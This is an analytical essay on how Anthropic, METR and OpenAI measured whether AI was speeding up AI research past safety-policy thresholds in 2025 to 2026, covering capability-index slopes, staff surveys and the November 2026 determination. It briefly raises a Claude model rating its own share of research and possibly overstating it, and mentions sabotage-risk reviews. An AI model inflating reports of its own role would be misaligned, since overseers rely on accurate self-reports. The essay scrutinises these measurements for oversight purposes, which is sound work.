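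METR's open-ended tests avoid the selection problem because METR set the task before seeing any results, so nobody could pick out failures afterwards. The task was to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The staff also didn't work for the company whose model they were judging. However, the result covers only one kind of task, and the graders knew that AI had produced the designs.

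METR also used qualitative evidence in its assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026. The interviews with Anthropic's staff are valuable as a source on messier work because, as Lorica notes, much of the evidence for faster progress came from tasks with clear answers. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own. Researchers did report "signs of life". The interviews have the weaknesses of any staff testimony, but METR could compare them with internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially, so METR was not simply confirming what it already believed.

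Some parts of research judgment can be measured. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A project involves many such decisions, and if ten of them were independent, Claude would match the human on all ten only about 1% of the time at the April rate (0.64^10 ≈ 0.012). This calculation understates Claude's ability, because researchers can recover from a poor step and a different choice isn't always a worse one. But it shows why a model that chooses well most of the time may still need a person to guide a long project.

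### Criticism by an internal team

An internal critic such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team can examine confidential results and question the people who produced them, which few outsiders can do. The two officers who make the determination also hear the team's objections before the decision is final.

The value of such a review as public evidence depends on how much of it the company publishes. The system card for Opus 4.6 has no section on what the team criticised, so readers learn that a review took place but not whether the team found the argument convincing. METR later identified significant problems with the staff survey. Either the internal team had raised the same problems and the officers knew that their main evidence was weak, or it didn't raise them and the review was less thorough than it sounds.

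Anthropic published both an internal review and METR's external review of its October 2025 practice report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Readers can compare the two to see whether the internal reviewers missed something that METR noticed, or raised objections that METR didn't have the information to raise. However, the internal reviewers work for the company whose conclusion they are testing.

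### Claude's rating of its own share of research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. The rating scale, proposed by Epoch AI, runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works fully autonomously. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. Leading is level 4, where AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

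According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did this work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI contribution. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

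This method covers far more work than three examples or 16 survey respondents could, and it includes successes as well as failures. But the result depends heavily on how the rating model distinguishes collaborating from leading. Suppose Claude led 15% of the work and collaborated on another 75%. If the rating model misclassified 15% of that collaborative work as leading, the reported share led by Claude would be 26%. Work in which a person and a model take turns proposing and correcting ideas could easily be rated either way.

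A separate copy of Claude isn't an independent rater, because two copies can share biases. The records may also be biased towards AI, because a model's session leaves a detailed transcript, whereas a researcher who spends an hour deciding which experiment to run may leave a one-line message. Anthropic could check for both problems by having both the people who did the work and outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks.

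The increase since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, a rater that routinely mistook collaboration for leadership should have reported more than 1% in February, unless there was much less collaboration then. The finding that no work was fully autonomous is also fairly strong, because if Claude tends to overrate its own role, the true level of autonomy is lower than reported.

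Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% refers to working time, and that part no longer took people any time while the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data to monitor measures like this one.

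## The measured pace of AI progress

Staff uplift and the share of research that Claude leads describe how Anthropic works, while the doubled-progress threshold concerns how fast the models improve as a result. To measure that speed, Anthropic and METR put many models on one scale, plot their scores against time and check whether the line has become steeper.

### From test scores to a rate

The scale is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. In a simple form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

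s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Once the difficulties are known, a few benchmarks are enough to place a new model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

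Saturation affects an index too. In this formula, a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. If a strong model scores close to 100% on most of its benchmarks, a few wrongly marked questions can therefore shift its capability estimate a lot.

To test for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is b₂ / b₁, where b₁ and b₂ are the points models gained per year before and after that date. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend in METR's chart of AECI at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, models used to gain about 15 points a year. A straight line on this scale corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do, so a ratio of 2 means that this length doubles in half the time it used to.

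The ratio depends on only a few models. Suppose Anthropic had eight models evenly spaced over the past year, and the last one's score was 3 points too low. Correcting that score would make the recent slope about 1.75 points a year steeper and raise the ratio from 1.9 to just over 2. Errors of that size are common. On the public index, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

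A single large jump can also look like a steeper trend. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.7, it placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend set by Anthropic's earlier models, or about five months of progress at the earlier pace. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above that trend. One reading was that Anthropic had built one unusually good model and otherwise kept progressing at the same pace.

Mowshowitz notes that someone can still argue for a jump without a lasting change in pace by looking only at public models, but not after including METR's data on internal models. Including those models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, there could have been both a jump and a steeper slope. When dprkay allowed for both, the data fitted well with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The figure was 1.69 when the faster trend was set to start ten weeks after an early version of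 Mythos Preview.

Fitting two straight lines assumes that the pace was constant within each period. To test for acceleration, Epoch AI compared several shapes, including one straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and smooth curves such as an exponential. If progress follows a smooth, accelerating curve, the slope since October 2025 is an average over that period, and the current pace is higher.

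### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to. The scores behind the main estimate therefore came from Anthropic.

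| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |
| dprkay's fit with a jump and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay's fit with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

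The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. It leaves out, for example, the choice of which models to include. Much of the wider range comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to many of the other values.

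The difficulty assumption matters because the scale has no natural unit, so nobody can check directly that ten points near the top represent the same improvement as ten points lower down. If ten points near the top represented only as much improvement as seven lower down, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.33, even though the models' answers were the same.

Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including their models could make the estimate less informative about Anthropic.

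METR's overall judgment of about 2, which most of the team shared, also used evidence that Anthropic redacted. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. A short report can easily omit that limit. For example, AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

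In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress below a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests were saturating.

According to Brinsa, the private version of the same risk report had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

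A rough calculation supports METR's suggestion. The table gives the chance that the true value is at least 2, assuming that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low and that errors are proportional to the value. The smaller error comes from METR's 95% interval for AECI. The larger one comes from treating METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a 90% interval, although METR gave it no percentage.

| Point estimate | Chance of at least 2, with a typical error of 17% | Chance of at least 2, with a typical error of 29% |
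|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1% | 8% |
| 1.9 | 37% | 42% |
| 1.97 | 46% | 48% |
| 2.03 | 54% | 52% |

Anthropic believes its estimate was probably too high, which would lower these chances somewhat. AECI's error may also overstate or understate the error in the indicator behind the 1.97. But no plausible correction makes 1.97 strong evidence that the true value is below 2. An estimate of 2.03 would have put Anthropic above the threshold while providing nearly the same evidence about the true value.

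An estimate rules out a factor of 2 with 95% confidence only if it is below about 1.5 with the smaller error, or below 1.3 with the larger one. Showing with the same confidence that the factor was at least 2 requires an estimate above 2.6 or 3.0, respectively. Every AECI estimate in METR's main analysis and every estimate from dprkay falls in the wide range between these thresholds, where measurement alone can't settle the question. Anthropic would need smaller errors, not just more decimal places, or a rule for what to do when the evidence is consistent with both answers.

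### Lagging and leading indicators

AECI scores of finished models lag behind changes in the pace of research, because researchers first have to turn a new idea into a working method, train a model with it and test the result. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the long first stage of training, may take three to six months longer to appear in scores than improvements to later stages. Staff also need time to learn how to use a better model in their research.

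Averaging over a year adds to the delay. If progress ran at 1.5 times the old pace for nine months and 2.5 times for the next three, the average would be 1.75. A company whose threshold was a yearly average of 2 would still report being below it, although its current pace was 2.5.

Leading indicators change earlier. They include measurements from unfinished training runs, estimates of how efficiently new algorithms use computing power, and forecasts of the next model's results. In May, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic report evidence that could serve as more leading indicators of AI progress. The 1.97 figure came from one such indicator, and METR saw several others in the autumn.

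These measures give earlier warning, but each depends on an extra assumption about how it relates to finished models. An algorithm that saves computing power in a small experiment may save less in a full-sized training run. A forecast can be consistently too high or too low for months before anyone can compare it with a real model. Counts of merged code are available every day, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold increase in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

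Benchmark scores for unreleased models are useful because they are available before a public launch but still measure a trained model. METR dated these models from when most Anthropic employees could use them, which avoids mistaking a delayed launch for slow research.

Even so, an index can miss the abilities that will speed up later research. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, compared two results for Model 2, an unreleased model in Anthropic's August report. It was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for a narrow purpose and hadn't given it many general skills. A model like that could speed up research long before the AECI slope changed. But Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview on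 the same test, so a single result from the test deserves caution.

### Which earlier period to use

Each ratio also depends on its baseline. METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger. If models recently gained 29 points a year, the ratio is 1.93 with an earlier pace of 15 points a year and 1.71 with a pace of 17. A baseline difference of two points a year therefore changes the ratio by more than the gap between Anthropic's 1.97 and the threshold.

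A short baseline period may be unusually slow or fast, while a long one may combine periods in which developers trained models in very different ways. If the baseline starts later, AI may also have already helped with the research. If AI had made progress 10% faster during the baseline period, a measured ratio of 1.9 would mean that later progress was about 2.1 times as fast as progress without that help. Under its policy, Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by using a period before AI contributed much, but it still has to judge when that period ended.

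The measured pace also depends on which company's models are counted. The best score on Epoch's public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company's pace had roughly doubled once, at different times, so the two doublings did not combine to make the field's best models improve four times as fast as before 2024.

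Anthropic had roughly doubled its own earlier pace, but it exceeded OpenAI's pace after 2024 by much less. The comparison with its own past fits Anthropic's threshold better, since that threshold concerns acceleration at the company. But OpenAI's example shows that a developer can double its pace without much help from AI, because nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration.

### How much of the change AI caused

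METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's estimate of AI's share as "perhaps ≈80%". The estimate is subjective and did not come from a statistical model, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

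Individual researchers described different causes. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. These accounts could all be right about different parts of the company, but they don't show what percentage each cause contributed.

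nostalgebraist proposed that Anthropic's acceleration was the same one OpenAI had experienced in 2024, arriving later. On this view, its main cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR's finding about compute doesn't exclude this, because a better training method can make models improve faster while compute grows at its old rate. Tom Davidson makes a related point. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier, with reinforcement learning as his example, though he also thinks that AI greatly increased the labour available for research.

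A user in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis quoted Anthropic as attributing an earlier acceleration to specific human research advances "made without meaningful assistance" from the models of the time. Anthropic's explanation could be right for the earlier period and METR's for October 2026, since the models had improved in between.

Future scores could help separate these explanations. A new training method might raise the pace only once, whereas AI's contribution should grow as the models get better. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old one only recently, which would fit growing help from AI. But a series of new training methods could produce the same pattern, and there are too few models to distinguish it confidently from noise.

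Even complete data wouldn't always give one correct figure for AI's share of a speedup. Suppose extra staff alone would make progress 1.2 times as fast, AI alone would make it 1.6 times as fast, and together they make it 1.92 times as fast. If we count the staff first, AI adds 0.72 of the total gain of 0.92, or 78%. If we count AI first, it adds 0.60, or 65%. The results differ because staff and AI increase each other's effect, and how to divide that extra gain between them is a choice.

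Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives nearly the same result (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). This is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of one, and 80% would satisfy almost any reading of "substantial". Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion depends on accepting METR's overall estimate of about 2, because if the true pace were 1.4, there would be no doubling to attribute.

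## How Anthropic combined the evidence, 2025 to November 2026

Each time Anthropic released a much stronger model, it had to combine test scores, survey answers, staff impressions and estimates of the pace of progress into one verdict. It had no fixed formula, and the evidence that mattered most changed as older tests saturated. Until February 2026, the company mainly asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. From April, it asked whether models could replace its whole research staff, or whether AI was doubling the pace of progress. The last row of the table is the only one in which Anthropic found that a threshold had been met.

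| Determination | What decided it | What counted for little | How Anthropic worded its certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Scores below most bars; four of four surveyed researchers said no | A coding test that the model had passed | The evidence "confirms" that the model does not pose these risks |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Scores, a survey of 18 staff and qualitative impressions together | Scores on their own | "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult" |
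| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Impressions and a survey of 16 staff | Both suites of research tasks | Threshold not crossed, but there is "uncertainty around whether this threshold has been reached" |
| Risk report, February 2026 | The same impressions and survey | Research tasks; plots of the pace of progress | Risk "very low"; "low confidence" in the estimate of pace |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Daily use; the view that people had caused the recent speedup | The measured speedup itself | Less confidence than for any earlier model |
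| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Daily use and sampled failures; no sustained doubling caused by AI | Staff opinions on replacement | Model well below human engineers |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Leading indicators of pace, below a factor of 2 | Task-based tests | "we are less confident in this assessment"; risk "low" |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | No sustained doubling attributable to AI; model could not replace staff | Small gains in research ability over Mythos 5.1 | Model "far from substituting" for researchers |
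| Mythos 5.2, November 9, 2026 | Model did not seem close to replacing staff | What later models might do | Threshold not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| Securities filing, November 10, 2026 | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | What current models had shown | "we have met this threshold" |

### From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

Opus 4 was an easy case because the scores and the survey agreed, with one exception. A task designed by METR required the model to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had decided in advance that a success rate of 20% would be too high to rule out the ability to do software tasks of two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, or 33%. Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out.

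That was reasonable, since a pass proves little and the test concerned only the lower checkpoint. But if a company drops every test that a model passes and keeps every test that it fails, the remaining tests will always favour "not crossed". The number of dropped tests is therefore also evidence, because a model that has passed nine tests out of ten is probably closer to the threshold than one that has passed one.

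Anthropic handled a similar doubt about biological weapons differently in the same system card. It had not found that Opus 4 crossed the relevant threshold but couldn't clearly rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a provisional precaution.

By November 2025 Anthropic was warning that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its thresholds, both for AI research and for weapons. Opus 4.5 was scoring high on the tests, and parts of the thresholds were either inherently uncertain or needed better measurement. More tests of the same kind would help only with the first problem. The company expected models to soon solve every well-defined short task that a human expert can do, while still struggling with long projects and collaboration. If that happened, short tests could no longer show that a model was below a threshold.

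The company still judged that Opus 4.5 could not do a junior researcher's job. It believed the model would investigate and communicate worse than a junior colleague, lose coherence over several weeks and lack broad situational judgment. These were predictions rather than trial results. Anthropic also thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolds "may not be very far away" from the threshold. Three months later, when it assessed Opus 4.6, it wrote that such models "may be close".

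Most of the benchmark evidence against crossing was gone by then, so Anthropic had to rely on the survey and the impressions. It determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold. On the next page, it gave uncertainty about whether the model had reached that threshold as a reason for preparing a report on the risk of sabotage. If that uncertainty was serious, Anthropic had not firmly ruled the threshold out. When it had similar doubts about Opus 4 and biology, it declined to rule out the threshold, whereas with Opus 4.6 it declared the threshold uncrossed and took most of the precautions anyway. The practical difference was small, but anyone who read only the determination would have thought the matter more settled than it was.

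The February risk report used firmer language. In its summary, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" the activities that research requires. In the detailed section, it wrote that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point, which could also describe a model one or two releases away. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 might be approaching entry-level staff on well-defined tasks with clear success criteria. A model could be near a junior researcher on such tasks and still be far from replacing a whole research department. But Anthropic also wrote that this gap was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests, and the summary left that out.

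Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated research "very low", the most reassuring of the four risk ratings in the report. This is surprising because it had just described its case for ruling out the entry-level researcher threshold as weaker than for any earlier model. It rated the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons low with substantial uncertainty.

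### The argument for Opus 4.6, premise by premise

To get from a survey about junior jobs to a very low risk of catastrophe, Anthropic needed four claims:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. A model that cannot do this work cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy, so models will be able to automate it before they can automate research in other dangerous fields.
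4. As long as no model can fully automate research in any of these fields, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low.

Opus 4.6 probably couldn't do a junior researcher's work, but the published evidence for that claim was weak. The survey's answer scale could not distinguish a small chance from one just below 50%, and Anthropic gave no counts for its impressions or for the failures it found in its staff's use of Claude Code.

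The strongest part of the argument is the inference that AI that cannot do junior work cannot automate all of AI research, because a research organisation includes junior jobs. Even AI that could do junior work might fall short, since senior work is presumably harder to automate.

METR objected that Anthropic had assumed the early-proxy claim. The ability to automate AI research gives early warning of danger in another field only if models gain that ability first. Suppose models could automate the design of cyberattacks once they reached 70 on some scale of ability, and could automate AI research at 80. A check based on AI research would not flag a model at 75, even though it could already automate the design of cyberattacks.

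METR thought the claim was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. It suggested comparing AI with human experts in several fields, running randomised trials of how much AI helps in each, or asking experts what happened when they tried to automate their own work. For very weak models, simple benchmark results could be enough. METR did not investigate the claim deeply, because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

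The claim is plausible because AI research happens mostly on computers and programs can check much of it, whereas biology also needs laboratories and skilled hands. But cybersecurity has the same advantages, and Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's current cybersecurity tests and showed signs of abilities that the company had expected only later. These results don't show that the model could automate research on cyberattacks, but they make it risky to assume that AI research will be automated first. Anthropic had also become more confident in the link between AI research and broader research abilities without publishing a reason. In May 2025 it called AI research a "potential early warning sign" for those abilities, and by February 2026 it was using it as "our early proxy".

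METR's other main objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. Its example was AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people still choose the overall direction. If choosing a direction takes 10% of a project's time and AI makes everything else almost instant, the project goes about ten times as fast. But if half of the other 90% is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI can't shorten the wait, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The acceleration therefore depends on what slows research down, and can't be determined just by finding that the model can't replace a junior colleague.

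Anthropic's wording supports METR on this point. In the same risk report, the company described the dangerous capability as one that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It concluded that its models did not have this capability, but its main argument covered only full automation. To assess acceleration, it plotted its models' improvement over time, expressed as the extra computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. Exponential progress appeared "relatively steady" for about a year, though Anthropic called the work early-stage and had low confidence in the estimate. The survey's median uplift of 100% would have supported its conclusion a little, because in Cotra's square-root model twice the labour makes algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast.

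An argument that depends on several likely claims can still be weak. Suppose the claim about junior work is 95% likely to be true, and the claims about the early proxy and full automation are each 90% likely. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 77% (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9). That leaves a 23% chance that the argument fails to provide the intended reassurance, which is high for a rating of "very low". This is not the chance of a catastrophe, because the model could still do no harm if a claim were false.

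### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the published evidence inadequate to establish this. If it had been able to use only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not at or very near the point of full automation, but was uncertain about the main step in Anthropic's reasoning, that the lack of full automation was sufficient to consider the risk low.

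Anthropic privately shared with METR an analysis of how its staff used the model, scores on a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered these meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough.

Evidence from outside Anthropic persuaded METR. METR's own measurements of Opus 4.6 included a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks and early results from a test called MirrorCode. Twelve hours is well short of a research project that lasts weeks, although the interval around the estimate reached 66 hours. The public had also been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was substantially automating any dangerous field of science.

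Public use addresses the early-proxy problem well because it covers many fields directly and does not require assuming which one AI will automate first. It can also show acceleration, since a large speedup in an open scientific field would be hard to miss. It is weaker evidence about secret work, because a weapons programme would not announce its progress and Anthropic's own research was also largely hidden. A sceptical reader who had only the published argument on the day of release would have been right to withhold agreement, even though the conclusion later looked correct.

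### Mythos Preview and the question of cause

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3 of its policy, according to *Section 2*, part of an online summary of the model's system card. The new policy put less emphasis on deciding whether a model had crossed each threshold and more on the overall level of risk. It also requires Anthropic to discuss how any new model significantly more capable than its predecessors affects the previous risk report.

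By April the estimated pace had changed from "relatively steady" to clearly rising. *Overview*, another part of the summary, reports that the slope of Anthropic's capability index had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the analysis placed the break between the old trend and the new one. Most of that range lies above 2, so if the measured pace had been the only criterion, Anthropic would have struggled to defend a finding that AI had not crossed the threshold.

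Anthropic made that finding because it attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. The threshold concerns progress caused by AI, so the cause of the speedup mattered as much as its size, but the cause is harder to check than the rate of progress. Anthropic could point to particular human ideas, but AI can speed up the experiments that turn a person's idea into a working method. The company also relied on its estimate that a fourfold increase in staff output was far too small to double the rate of progress, and on daily use, in which the model seemed far from replacing researchers. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

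For Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic again relied on both the lack of a sustained doubling caused by AI and evidence from daily work. In July, it judged that Opus 5 had research abilities similar to those of Mythos 5 and was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for both models, but the explanation that had decided the question in April was becoming less secure.

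### The August report

The August risk report covered models up to July 15. Anthropic was still fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025, but it now believed that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" since then, as Zinner quotes from the report. In April the company could still attribute the faster progress to people. With AI now part of the explanation, the verdict depended much more on whether the speedup had reached a factor of 2.

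Anthropic publicly placed it below 2, though with less confidence than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Its task-based tests had once ruled out the question without an estimate of pace, but they were saturating. Anthropic also rated the overall risk from automated research as "low", according to Benzinga, up from "very low" in February.

METR considered the July models low-risk but still found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These views were consistent because METR regarded the threshold as an early warning that should come before the danger. According to Zinner, METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. "Not crossed" was therefore a fair summary of what informed people believed, but it overstated their certainty, given that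 one of Anthropic's private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

On September 22, when it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development. This could be true even if Anthropic had measured development at twice its earlier pace or more, as long as the speedup was brief or its cause was unclear. Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

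### Not met on November 9, met on November 10

The change first appeared in a document for investors, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before a planned public sale of shares. Zinner compared the original filing with its two amendments. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the first amendment, on November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on November 10, it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

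The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the threshold also covers progress the company expects across its research as a whole.

Suppose, using invented figures, that progress over the past year was 1.9 times as fast as the baseline and Anthropic forecasts that it will be 2.4 times as fast over the coming year. Because Mythos 5.2 can't replace the research staff and progress up to its release was less than twice as fast as the baseline, the company can say that the model hasn't met the threshold. But the forecast of 2.4 satisfies the policy's condition on expected speed, even if nothing about the model changes.

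Anthropic's declaration that the threshold was met also implied that automation plausibly accounted for a substantial part of the doubling. This was a large change from April, when Anthropic had said that faster progress did not count because human research advances explained it.

The two statements are harder to reconcile as communication. Anthropic's forecasts can hardly have changed overnight, so it probably had most of the evidence behind the filing when it published the system card. Someone who read only the card would have learned that the newest model was below the threshold and that Anthropic promised more information soon about overall trends in acceleration, but not that the company was about to declare the threshold met. Anthropic may have needed another day to complete its decision, but the card was the document that people interested in the model's safety were most likely to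 read.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the card's finding because METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, only days earlier. He called Anthropic's decisions about such thresholds "a function of vibes", meaning that it gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, though he thought the results were usually good. His objection is stronger against the overall verdict than against the statement about Mythos 5.2, because a central estimate of 1.9 makes it hard to argue that a company whose models are still improving should expect to stay below 2, but doesn't show that the company had already observed a doubling. Cotra had concluded on November 6 that Anthropic was already past the threshold.

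Relying on expectations avoids waiting for lagging indicators such as the scores of finished models, and Anthropic had admitted that it missed one acceleration until afterwards. A company that waits until it is certain the pace has doubled may find that it has already tripled. Anthropic may also have declared early because a company selling shares can be liable for leaving a material risk out of its registration statement. A system card carries no such liability to investors, which may help explain why Anthropic disclosed more in the filing.

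The determination is difficult to evaluate because, according to Zinner, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment but could not publish them. The sentence in the filing would apply to a doubling expected within three months or within three years, though the first calls for much more urgent action. Anthropic also said it was still assessing the underlying data and the implications of having met the threshold.

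## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached their determinations

On November 17, 2026, a week after Anthropic declared its threshold met, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and determined that the model meets OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, the company's name for automated AI research. This threshold is lower than Anthropic's, since it requires only the equivalent of a good engineering assistant for every researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for admitting the result but doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks that came with it would be enough when they mattered most.

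OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as the efficient model for everyday work. Sol did not reach High. OpenAI therefore judged two finished models separately, whereas Anthropic's declaration rested on models it had not yet built.

OpenAI called Astra the first model at this level that it was "deploying externally". It must therefore have judged every model it released from GPT-5 in August 2025 until GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to be below High. An unreleased model could still have reached High earlier. That possibility matters more for AI research than for weapons or hacking, because a model can speed up OpenAI's research without being released.

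### Five research tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI assessed GPT-5 with tests that included fixing software bugs, entering machine-learning competitions and replicating research papers. By the summer of 2026, the company had replaced much of this set of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two reasons. Monorepo-Bench, in which models make requested changes to a large body of code, was becoming saturated. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of problems that had delayed the company's own projects, turned out to include some that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Unsolvable problems make models look further from a threshold than they are, because even a perfect researcher would fail them.

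The new suite, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol, has five tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days | Share of bugs solved |
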